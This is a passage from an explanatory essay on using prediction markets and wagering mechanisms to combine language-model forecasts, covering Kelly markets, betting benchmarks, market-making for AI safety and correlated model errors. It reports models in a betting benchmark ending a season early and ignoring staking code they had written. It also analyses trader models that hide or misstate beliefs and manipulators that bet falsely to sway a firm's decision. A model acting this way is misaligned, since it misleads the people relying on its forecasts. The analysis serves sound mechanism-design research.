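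The experiment as a whole was inconclusive under Qian's published rule. A separate part, which involved no betting and looked at how groups of agents respond to incentives, never reached the conditions its prediction required.

### When the evidence is spread across agents

Qian also showed a single agent the signals of several others at once. In one case, the first signal was a random coin flip and the second showed whether the flip matched a hidden bit. Neither signal is informative about the bit alone, but together they determine it. An agent that saw both gained 0.62 of the possible 0.69 nats. Two traders with one signal each would each assign the bit a probability of 0.5, and the price in a Kelly market would stay at 0.5 because the market can only average its traders' beliefs.

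The agent did worse with three noisy sensors, one for each flip. Since the sensors err independently, it is correct to multiply the three separate probabilities, which yields 1.10 nats. The agent that saw all three readings together gained only 0.64. This 0.47-nat difference was the largest Qian found between a model's joint beliefs and the product of its individual ones. Two overlapping signals that determined all three flips gave the agent the full 2.08 nats, but when Qian added a redundant third signal, the gain fell to 1.77.

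A Kelly market handles the three sensors badly too. If all three are right, each trader gives the true state a probability of 0.9 × 1/4, so the price is 0.225, whereas multiplication gives 0.73. So when models hold separate pieces of evidence, a designer probably needs to combine the evidence before the betting starts.

### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) set language models a much harder task. Each model received a bankroll, scaled to £100,000 in the results, and bet on the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. On each of 120 matchdays, it saw the bookmakers' odds and could write code to build forecasts from past results and player statistics. It then bet on who would win or on the number of goals. The score was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which the Kelly rule maximises. Five models played the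 season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss per bet above the bookmakers' (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six ended with nothing.

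The main cause was poor forecasting. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds. At fair odds, a full Kelly bettor's log wealth falls by exactly this excess on every bet. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets a season on average, so full Kelly staking would have reduced its log wealth by about 1.8 nats, a loss of 84 percent of its money. Its actual loss was much smaller because it staked much less than full Kelly. In one run, it cut its bets to pennies after working out that it couldn't beat the market.

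Poor staking worsened the others' results. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in 9 runs the model used no principled rule when it bet. In 7 runs the model wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never called it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but it repeatedly misformatted its commands and accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98 percent of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

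The models were also slow to learn from results. In 7 runs the model never refitted its forecasts after the season began, and in 8 it declared the season over while matches remained. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained no Premier League record for the club. One GLM-5 run noticed that its apparent advantage on Luton's matches came from this gap and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on the two other newly promoted clubs, which posed a similar problem. Runs in which the model kept updating its forecasts lost 11 percent on average, compared with 70 percent for runs in which it never did, though the stronger models also updated more.

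Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the task. The odds included a margin of about 5.3 percent, so even a bettor who forecast as well as the bookmakers would have lost money. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, given a week to prepare, made 5.1 percent on 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, these bets had a 38 percent chance of losing money overall, so one season is weak evidence of skill. Every model's training data also included data from after the season. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of a match it was about to bet on, although Grady and colleagues found no sign that models exploited such knowledge. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well manage money better.

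Most of the staking failures would disappear if a ledger placed the bets, but the forecasting failures would remain. In a market of models, though, a model loses money to others with better forecasts rather than to a bookmaker, as happened here.

### Stakes as a sign of confidence

Even if a model can't follow the Kelly rule, the size of its bets may still indicate how sure it is. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this with 100 math and logic questions. Six language models answered the questions, and three others predicted whether each answer would be right. In half the runs, the predictors gave only a yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million imaginary coins and also bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. After each of four rounds of 25 questions, they learned which predictions had been correct.

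Stakes made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5 percent with them and 79.1 percent without. With nine runs of each kind, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9 percent of the time. Between the first round and the last, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with stakes and 3 without, but the predictors with stakes started 4 points lower.

Much of the improvement probably came from learning which models were weak. Two of the six answered 22 and 38 percent of the questions correctly, and the other four each answered at least 90 percent correctly. Always predicting failure for those two and success for the other four would have been right 86 percent of the time, about as accurate as the staking predictors were by the last round.

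The stakes themselves were informative.

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74 percent |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76 percent |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89 percent |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99 percent |

This pattern may exaggerate how well the models judged individual questions. Todasco groups the bets by number of coins instead of by share of the bankroll, and the average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 6.7 million. Predictors could therefore place larger bets in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. The stakes also can't be converted into probabilities, because one balance had to cover 150 bets a round. With only a single bet to make at even odds, a Kelly bettor with a 74 percent chance of being right would stake 48 percent of its money.

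Asking the other predictors for a probability instead of a yes or no would have made the comparison more useful. The study shows that a stake contains more information than a yes or no, but not that it contains more than a stated probability. The predictors also bet separately at fixed odds rather than in a market with each other, so no money moved from the worse predictors to the better ones.

### One model sets the price and another argues

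Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different use of market ideas in his 2020 blog post *AI safety via market making*. Two models work on a yes-or-no question that a human will judge. One, the market maker, estimates the probability that the human will say yes at the end of the process. The other, the trader, writes whatever argument will move that probability furthest. The market maker then revises its probability in light of the argument, and the process repeats until the probability stops changing. After training, developers keep the market maker and discard the trader.

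The idea comes from imagining a trader who can change the chance of the event it bets on. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 0.60. If the trader has an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 0.90, it can buy "yes" first and expect a profit of 50 percent. If it also has an argument that would lower the chance to 0.30, it can buy "no" at 0.40 and expect 75 percent, so it uses the second argument. If the price is stable, the trader has no profitable argument left, and the price approximates what the human would believe after hearing every argument the trader can find.

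The trader must care only about its current step. If it also cares about later steps, it can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces, or by arguing for the wrong answer first and then correcting it. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage because he expects checking that a model isn't planning across steps at all to be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

An older proposal, AI safety via debate, has two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Hubinger's version should cover all the persuasive positions instead of two, but it shares the problem that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. To address this, he proposes letting the trader question an earlier copy of itself and expose its lies. The trader earns a reward for a rebuttal because it moves the price again.

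A commenter on the post also objected that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the human in the market has to reach the right answer from the arguments presented. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the human can check only one addition at a time. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single addition by repeatedly halving the list, but the market's trader has to present every addition. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's answers for each half of the list. That works only if those answers are already reliable, and many questions have no obvious smaller parts.

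Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* is a toy version, built for a 2024 course, that omits the training step. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which the same language model acted as market maker and trader, again without training for either role. No human took part. The market maker gave an initial probability with its reasoning, and the trader then argued against it. The exchange stopped after ten judgements, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. That is a loose standard, because probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.55 count as settled even though the answer has just changed from no to yes.

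Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and final judgements on one test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), one of everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and three of moral judgement. The table gives the average change in percentage points for each model family.

| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
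| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper prints −1.0 for the GPT family on justice, but its five individual results average −0.3.

These averages hide large differences between models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while the smallest Qwen model got worse on two. Most of the average Llama gain on TruthfulQA comes from one model that gained 17 points, and the other three gained about 1 point on average. In the GPT family, the smallest model improved on all five tests, but the two open-weight models each got worse on four. A trader that argues against whatever the market maker believes will sometimes persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

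It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed. Gho and colleagues compared the model's first answer with its final judgement after several rounds of reasoning. Asking the same model to reconsider several times without any trader might have produced some of the gain. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes raised accuracy more from its own starting point.

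The Bayesian result doesn't apply here, because no trader holds wealth. The probability is one model's judgement after reading arguments, not a weighted average of several traders' beliefs, and a trader that has misled the market maker on a hundred questions has just as much influence on the next. A designer could add wealth by entering the market maker's first and final probabilities as two traders in a Kelly market. Once the answers were known, money would move to the final probability for a model like the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, and probably to the first for the open-weight GPT models.

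## Thin markets and traders who share the same errors

Qian's live betting pools had three agents each. In a market that small, a single bet moves the price, and a trader that takes this into account can profit by hiding part of what it believes. More traders would help, but even a market with a thousand traders can forecast just as poorly if they are all copies of one model and get the same questions wrong.

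### When one bet moves the price

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price equals a Bayesian mixture by assuming that each trader takes the price as given, but a trader with half the money in the market has good reason to consider its own effect on the price.

Suppose traders A and B have 100 dollars each, and A gives an event a probability of 0.75 while B gives it 0.25. If both bet honestly, the price is 0.50, and A finishes with 150 dollars if the event happens and 50 if it doesn't. Now suppose A bets as though its probability were 0.50. The price falls to 0.375, so A pays less per contract on the event, and it finishes with 133 dollars if the event happens and 80 if it doesn't. By A's own probabilities, its expected log wealth is 0.029 nats higher than with honest betting, which is equivalent to a sure gain of 3 percent.

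*Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives this example with the two outcomes swapped. The paper is about Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up a set of goods. For one standard kind of buyer, prices and purchases follow the same formulas as in a Kelly market, with goods in place of contracts and tastes in place of probabilities.

A's best choice is to bet as though its probability were 0.583. This gains it 0.037 nats and moves the price to 0.417, while the mixture of the traders' real beliefs is still 0.50. If B also understates its disagreement, the two settle at 0.634 and 0.366. The price returns to 0.50, but only because their beliefs are mirror images. Less money changes hands, so after the event A has 1.7 times as much money as B instead of three times as much, and the market learns half as fast. Each trader also expects to do 0.031 nats worse than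 if both had been honest.

Chen and colleagues prove that misreporting can raise a trader's result by at most a factor of 1.445, or 0.37 nats of log wealth. In random markets with 10 to 30 buyers, the best misreports they found raised a buyer's result by at most 15 percent.

The case closest to the ceiling is worrying for forecasting because only one trader takes the outcome seriously. Suppose 100 traders have 100 dollars each. Ninety-nine of them give an event a probability of 0.0001, and the last gives it 0.60. If the last trader bets honestly, the price is 0.0061, and it ends up with 9,840 of the 10,000 dollars if the event happens. But hardly anyone else has money on the event, so a much smaller stake would win nearly as much. The trader does best by betting as though its probability were 0.11. It then ends up with 9,180 dollars if the event happens and 89 dollars instead of 40 if it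 doesn't, which is 0.28 nats better in expectation than betting honestly. The price drops to 0.0012, and if the event happens, the market loses 6.7 nats instead of 5.1.

So we have to look at how much of any one contract a trader holds, not just count the traders. This trader holds 98 percent of the contracts on the event. Chen et al. prove in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* that a group acting together can gain at most a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the largest share of any one good that it holds. A group that never holds more than a tenth of any contract can gain at most 11 percent, and the gain goes to zero as the market grows and every trader's share shrinks.

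To gain from understating its belief, a trader also needs to know how the others will bet. Suppose A bets as though its probability were 0.583 because it expects B to bet at 0.25, but B now agrees with A and bets at 0.75. By its own probabilities, A then expects to lose 0.044 nats, whereas it would expect to lose nothing if it bet its actual belief. *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (2021) proves, for a broader class of markets, that one strategy keeps the expected logarithm of a trader's share of the wealth from falling, whatever the others do. In a Kelly market, that strategy is to bet the true probabilities.

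A model trained to increase its balance could still find these tricks by trial and error. Having the ledger place the bets wouldn't prevent this, since the model could misstate its probability instead. The simplest defence is probably to train each model on the log loss of its own stated probabilities and use the balances only for bookkeeping, so that a model gains nothing by moving the price.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

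In a small market, a trader may also find nobody to bet with. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because few traders come to a market that has few traders. A trader that posts an order there also reveals what it knows with little chance of benefit. Their remedy is an automated market maker, which lets even a lone trader move the forecast.

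The standard design is Hanson's logarithmic market maker. It keeps count of the contracts it has sold, y on "yes" and n on "no", and computes a cost function

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The price of "yes" is the slope of C in y, which is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

With b set at 100 and no contracts sold, the price is 0.50. Buying the first 100 "yes" contracts costs 62 dollars and raises the price to 0.73.

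Under this formula, a trader that moves the price of "yes" from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. These amounts already include the cost of the trader's own effect on the price. The trader earns b dollars for each nat by which it reduces the price's log loss and loses b dollars for each nat it adds. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes each trader as facing a logarithmic scoring rule. That rule is proper, so a risk-neutral trader that trades once does best by moving the price to its own probability.

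The same rule gives the market maker's maximum loss. When we add up successive traders' profits, the intermediate prices cancel, and only the first and last remain. If the price of the correct outcome starts at 0.50 and ends at 1, the market maker loses b ln 2, or 69 dollars when b is 100. With N outcomes that start equally likely, it can lose at most b ln N, however many trades take place.

The designer chooses only b. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) shows that a trader with exponential utility and risk aversion a moves the log odds of the price a fraction 1/(1 + ab) of the way to the trader's own log odds. The last column below uses this result. The table assumes a starting price of 0.50 and a trader with a belief of 0.90 and a risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar.

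| b | Maximum loss per question (dollars) | Price after someone buys 10 contracts | Price after the cautious trader bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 69 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.5025 | 0.55 |

With a small b, any careless order can move the price a lot. Raising b steadies the price, but it costs more and prevents traders with little money or little appetite for risk from moving the price to the level their information supports. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) adds that this market maker adapts quickly but never converges, because b stays the same however much trading has taken place. According to *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017), keeping the price's bias constant requires setting b in proportion to the cash that traders are willing to spend. If the models' balances in the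 ledger grow, b should therefore grow too.

Changing the cost function doesn't remove this trade-off. Chen and Pennock prove that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be harder to move than the other at every price. They also calculate the smallest maximum loss that can guarantee a given depth, meaning the number of contracts needed to move the price by a given amount. To keep the price at least as hard to move everywhere as it is at 0.50 in the logarithmic design with a b of 100, a designer has to risk at least 50 dollars, compared with 69 for the logarithmic design itself. But the 50-dollar design moves the price by the same amount with each contract until it reaches 0 or 1, where a wrong prediction has infinite log loss, so the extra 19 dollars of risk seem worthwhile.

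For a market of models, the larger drawback is that the price is no longer a Bayesian mixture. If the traders are risk-neutral and have enough money, the final price is the last trader's belief. A trader's profit divided by b is the number of nats by which it improved on the price it found, so its balance is a running total of log scores rather than a credence. Balances still limit the harm a poor forecaster can do. Abernethy and colleagues prove that if a trader can't spend more than it has, its starting budget caps how much it can add to the market's total log loss. With 100 dollars and a b of 100, the cap is one nat in total.

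A designer who wants to keep the mixture can get some of the same benefit by adding a house trader to the Kelly market. Suppose a house trader with 200 dollars and a fixed belief of 0.50 joins A and B. A's best misreport is then 0.694 instead of 0.583, and the price is 0.486, close to the 0.50 that honest reports would give. But half the money now always backs 0.50, which pulls every price towards that value.

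### Wagers instead of prices

In a wagering mechanism, each model submits a prediction and a wager instead of trading at a price that its trades can move. The mechanism later pays each model according to how its score compares with the others'. The combined forecast is the average of the predictions, weighted by the wagers.

The standard version, the weighted-score mechanism, pays model i

w_i × (s_i − S),

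where w_i is its wager, s_i is its score under a proper scoring rule, and S is the average of all the models' scores, weighted by their wagers. The payments always sum to zero. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, identify two defects that matter when the participants are learning models.

A model that expects to beat the others also expects to gain more the more it wagers, so it should wager the maximum, while a model that expects to lose should wager zero. The wagers therefore show which models expect to beat the others but not by how much, which makes them poor weights.

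The other defect is that a model can sometimes expect to earn more by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. The average S includes the model's own score. With that score separated out, the payment is the model's wager, times its lead over the others' average score, times the others' share of all the money wagered. That share can be correlated with the outcome. Suppose a model with a wager of 1 thinks an event has an even chance. It also knows that the others have better evidence and will wager 9 in total if the event is going to happen and 1 if it isn't. Their share is then 0.9 if the event happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the model's score counts for more when it happens. The model's best report is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, although it believes 0.50. The distortion is smaller in larger pools. If the others wager 90 or 10 instead, the best report is 0.52.

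Luo and colleagues fix both defects with a family of mechanisms called WALLA. It pays model i

w_i × (s_i − b_i − c w_i),

where b_i is a baseline calculated only from the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

A model's prediction affects its payment only through s_i, which comes from a proper scoring rule, so reporting its true belief maximises its expected payment. This holds whatever the other models do and whatever the model would have concluded from seeing their reports, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. If the model expects its score to exceed the baseline by A, its expected payment is w_i A − c w_i². When A is positive, the best wager is A/(2c), which is proportional to the expected advantage. When A is negative, the best wager is zero.

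In the experiments, the score on a yes-or-no question was 1 minus the squared gap between the outcome and the forecast, and c was 1/2, so the best wager equaled A. If a model's belief is 0.80 and its rivals all forecast 0.50, then by its own belief its expected score is 0.84 and theirs is 0.75, so it wagers 0.09. With a belief of 0.95, it would wager 0.20. An overconfident model will therefore wager too much unless it learns from its losses.

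The payments no longer sum to zero, so the mechanism may run a deficit. If scores range from 0 to 1, the deficit is at most 1/(4c) per question, or 0.5 in the experiments, regardless of how many models take part. Raising c lowers this limit but also shrinks every wager.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the average of the others' scores, which can give a model a guaranteed profit. If two equally weighted rivals forecast 0.20 and 0.80, their scores average 0.66 whatever happens, while a third model that answers 0.50 is certain to score 0.75. The third model can collect the difference without any information about the question. WALLA II instead scores the average of the others' forecasts, which is 0.50 here, so the guaranteed profit disappears. However, a model can now profit when a rival's forecast improves, if the rival's error had been cancelling another model's and correcting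 it makes the average worse.

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model's predictions stayed fixed, while a small added network learned to set the wager from the model's internal state and past payouts. They mainly compared WALLA with a central version of stacking, in which one network takes the internal states of all four models as input and sets the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for WALLA I.

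| Test | Equal weights | Central stacking | WALLA | WALLA with calibrated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMedQA), one model sees the abstract | 76.5 | 84.8 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| The same, and another model sees an irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 87.2 |

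Luo and colleagues conclude that WALLA matches central weighting. That is fair for general knowledge and school science, but on biomedical papers WALLA trails by about 3 points. The last column gives WALLA an advantage because it uses adjusted model probabilities and the stacking column doesn't. Even so, WALLA recovers most of the gain over equal weights without access to any model's internal state, which matters if the models belong to competing companies.

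Another test gave the relevant evidence to only one of several copies of a model. The evidence tended to move that copy from near certainty towards an even chance. Weighting models by confidence did worse than weighting them equally, because the best-informed copy was the least confident. WALLA learned to give that copy the largest weight every time, but its forecasts got worse as the pool grew, probably because the uninformed copies' small wagers add up. The relative entropy of its forecasts from the correct probabilities was 0.022 with four copies and 0.126 with twelve, compared with 0.013 and 0.018 for stacking.

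The learned wagers also weren't quite the ones the theory recommends. On general knowledge, all four models lost money on average, even though a model can always avoid losses by wagering nothing. Some of those losses were within the margin of error, but an independent company that saw them would have reason to withdraw. Luo and colleagues trained the wagers in a way that discourages models from dropping out, and no model in the experiments tried to cheat, so the proven incentive to be honest remains untested.

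In WALLA, a model's record affects the forecast only through what its network has learned, not through accumulated winnings as in a Kelly market, so the model's weight can differ on every question. The specialist in rare software faults, which goes bankrupt in a Kelly market unless it can abstain, could wager almost nothing on ordinary patches and a lot on the one it understands.

### Many traders, few opinions

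None of these mechanisms helps when all the traders are wrong together. To see how much a crowd is worth in that case, suppose N forecasters each make errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. The variance of their average error has N terms of size v and N(N − 1) terms of size rv, all divided by N²:

(Nv + N(N − 1)rv)/N² = v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

If the forecasters were independent, an average of M of them would have a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters,

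M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

When r is zero, this is N. When r is 0.70, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.37 independent ones, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.70, or about 1.43, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between forecasters.

In a Kelly market, unequal wealth further lowers the effective number of independent traders. If h is the sum of the squared wealth shares, the same calculation gives 1/(h + r(1 − h)). Suppose one of ten traders holds half the money and the others split the rest equally. The effective number is 3.6 if their errors are independent and 1.3 if the correlation r between their errors is 0.70.

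*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for language models. In the main experiment, ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model traded through a logarithmic market maker with b = 100. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and offered one true answer and one false one. The copies traded one after another for three rounds per question. Each started with $100 and kept its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions.

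The correlation between two honest copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. All ten were right or all ten were wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. That gap is within the margin of error, and other runs of the ten-copy market scored 68.0 and 70.4 percent. The market was probably no worse than one copy, but these results don't show that it was better.

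Adding copies didn't help.

| Copies | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 percent | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6 percent | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0 percent | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0 percent | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6 percent | 1.48 |

The flat accuracy is the real evidence for the theory. Begin and colleagues treat the match between the last column and the theory as confirmation, but they calculated that column by putting the measured correlations into the theory's formula, so the two were almost certain to match.

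### Where the shared errors come from

Begin and colleagues blame preference optimisation, the training stage that teaches a model to produce answers people prefer. They compared models just before and just after this stage. The method they studied, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Error correlation (accuracy) before | Error correlation (accuracy) after |
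|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 (64.4 percent) | 0.80 (66.7 percent) |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 (67.9 percent) | 0.75 (78.1 percent) |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 (54.3 percent) | 0.64 (58.8 percent) |

Begin and colleagues rightly rely more on the Tulu figures, because the Princeton model was close to guessing before the stage, and guesses don't correlate. A later stage of Tulu training, which rewards answers a program can check, raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.83. A Llama model that had only been pretrained had a correlation of 0.36.

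The experiment is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model more alike, but it doesn't settle whether the training makes markets worse. When two traders are copies of one model, their error correlation mostly measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked twice. A model that answers consistently will have a high correlation even if its answers are excellent. The larger Tulu model's correlation rose by 0.28, but its accuracy also rose by 10 points, and most developers would gladly accept the higher correlation for that gain.

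The effective number can also rise merely because noise makes the copies more independent. Begin and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely affected accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation was only 0.21 and the effective number reached 3.4, the highest of any temperature they tried, but accuracy fell to 62 percent.

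The correlation between different models is more informative for a designer. Begin and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size. Two copies from the same family had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Two models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which makes ten such traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They didn't test whether preference training raises the correlation between families, which would do the most damage to a market of varied models.

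### Remedies, and a comparison with debate

Begin and colleagues tested three remedies. Mixing model families gave the lowest correlation, but this was measured on models answering alone, not trading. The other two used copies of one model. Giving each copy a different role, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 percent with roles and 70.4 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy was 66.0 percent. Roles are easy to add and seem harmless, so they are worth trying first. Even with roles, though, ten copies provided only as much information as two independent forecasters.

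Begin and colleagues also compared the market with debate, in which the agents read one another's answers before giving a final one. They told some of the ten agents to work out the true answer and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest and adversarial agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2 percent | 67.3 percent |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8 percent | 50.0 percent |
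| 1 and 9 | 59.6 percent | 44.0 percent |

Debate was more accurate when at least half the agents were honest, and the market was more accurate when most were not. A single agent's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 67.2 percent when it revised its own answer for three rounds, so extra rounds of thinking alone don't explain debate's advantage. The market never beat one honest copy answering by itself, which scored 70.2 percent, so it was resilient only in comparison with debate.

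The adversaries may not have been very effective either. If they had reliably bet on the opposite of what an honest copy would choose, the correlation between honest and adversarial errors would have been about −0.70, but it was −0.33.

In a further test, the experimenters' program used its knowledge of the true answer to cancel adversaries' bets whenever the price of that answer was already above 0.65. Market accuracy with eight adversaries rose from 55 to 77 percent. Begin and colleagues describe the adversaries as deterring themselves, but the agents didn't choose to skip these bets. Because the program cancelled bets only where the market was already right, an improvement was almost guaranteed. Traders that try to push the price toward a false answer and decide for themselves when to bet are a harder problem.

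The betting rule limits what we can learn about Kelly markets from the study, because agents bet less than the Kelly fraction. An agent bought an answer only when its stated confidence c was above the price p, and then spent a fraction c − p of its wealth. The Kelly fraction at a fixed price is (c − p)/(1 − p), so an agent with a confidence of 0.95 and a price of 0.60 spent 35 percent of its money instead of 88 percent. The agents also nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not they were right. The models were small by 2026 standards, and every question had two options. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, which probably makes shared errors more common than elsewhere.

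### Copies with fresh money

Developers can easily make a market look bigger by running the same model in several accounts. This leaves a Kelly market's price unchanged if the accounts split the model's original balance, but not if each gets new money.

Suppose trader A gives an event a probability of 0.90, trader B gives it 0.30, and each has 100 dollars. The price is 0.60. If the designer adds nine copies of A with 100 dollars each, the price rises to 0.845, even though no one has learned anything new about the event. The only change is that traders with A's forecast now hold ten times as much money as B, rather than the same amount.

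From then on, every settlement multiplies that ratio by the same factor as it would have without the copies. If the event happens, the ratio triples, to 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The copies therefore give A only a one-time head start of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If B is the better forecaster by 0.1 nats a question, it needs 23 questions to catch up. The market's maximum excess loss over A falls from 0.69 nats to 0.10, and its maximum excess loss over B rises from 0.69 to 2.4. Raising a Bayesian's prior probability of A from 1/2 to 10/11 has exactly the same effect. Luo and colleagues prove the same equivalence for models that reinvest their whole balance in a suitable wagering mechanism, where the starting budgets serve as the prior. Extra money for A makes sense if the designer has some reason to trust A more, other than its number of accounts.

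The Kelly price is an average of the traders' beliefs, so it can't rise above 0.90 however many copies of A join. A market maker protects less against overcounting. With b at 100, a single cautious trader with a belief of 0.90 moved the price from 0.50 to 0.75. If ten copies of that trader trade once each, the price reaches almost 0.90, as though each had brought separate evidence.

Copies also mislead traders that learn from the price. Abernethy and colleagues describe traders that each hold an equally large sample of data and treat the current price as a summary of the other traders' samples. A newcomer that arrives after ten others should give its own sample a weight of one eleventh. But if those ten were copies that had all seen the same sample, the right weight is one half, so a newcomer that uses one eleventh gives its own sample far too little weight.

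Repeated sampling helps when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, because averaging reduces the random variation. The designer can ask the model ten times and enter the average as one trader. This also avoids a problem in Qian's markets, where identical agents ended up with very different balances by chance.

When models are similar but not identical, it is sensible to divide the starting money equally among model families and then among the members of each family, so that a developer doesn't gain influence by releasing another variant. The families still share a good deal of error. At the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between families, four models from four families are equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasters, and adding more families could never raise the total above 2.5.

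## Manipulation by traders with other aims

Some traders gain more from moving the price than from winning their bets. Suppose a firm runs a market of models on whether a supplier's software update will work, and will install the update if the price is above 0.55. The supplier's own model estimates a 0.50 chance that the update will work but bets as though the chance were 0.90. This is manipulation, which means betting contrary to one's own estimate in order to move a price that someone will act on. Traders who hide their beliefs in a thin market do so to win more money there, but the supplier's model can lose every bet and still get the supplier a sale. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses a separate problem, interference with the event or measurement that settles a contract.

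### What a false bet costs

Suppose the supplier's model holds 20 percent of the money and all the other traders also believe the probability is 0.50. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities that traders bet on, so the false bet raises it by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, to 0.58, and the firm installs the update.

To measure the cost, we can compare the model with an honest twin that has the same balance and belief and faces the same price. If the update works, the model's wealth relative to the twin's is multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the update fails, it is multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The expected change in the logarithm is

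0.5 ln 1.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.51 nats.

The model's weight relative to the twin therefore falls by about 40 percent in a typical round. If it misreports for ten rounds and the event happens in five of them, it ends with 0.15 percent of the money and can move the price by only 0.0006.

A manipulator can lose much less by telling a smaller lie. If it bets as though the chance were 0.60, it moves the price by 0.02, a quarter as far, but loses only 0.02 nats a round, one twenty-fifth as much. It can keep that up for about 49 rounds before it has lost one nat. Whether moving the price by 0.02 is useful depends on how close the price without manipulation is to the point where somebody's decision changes.

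### Why manipulation might correct itself

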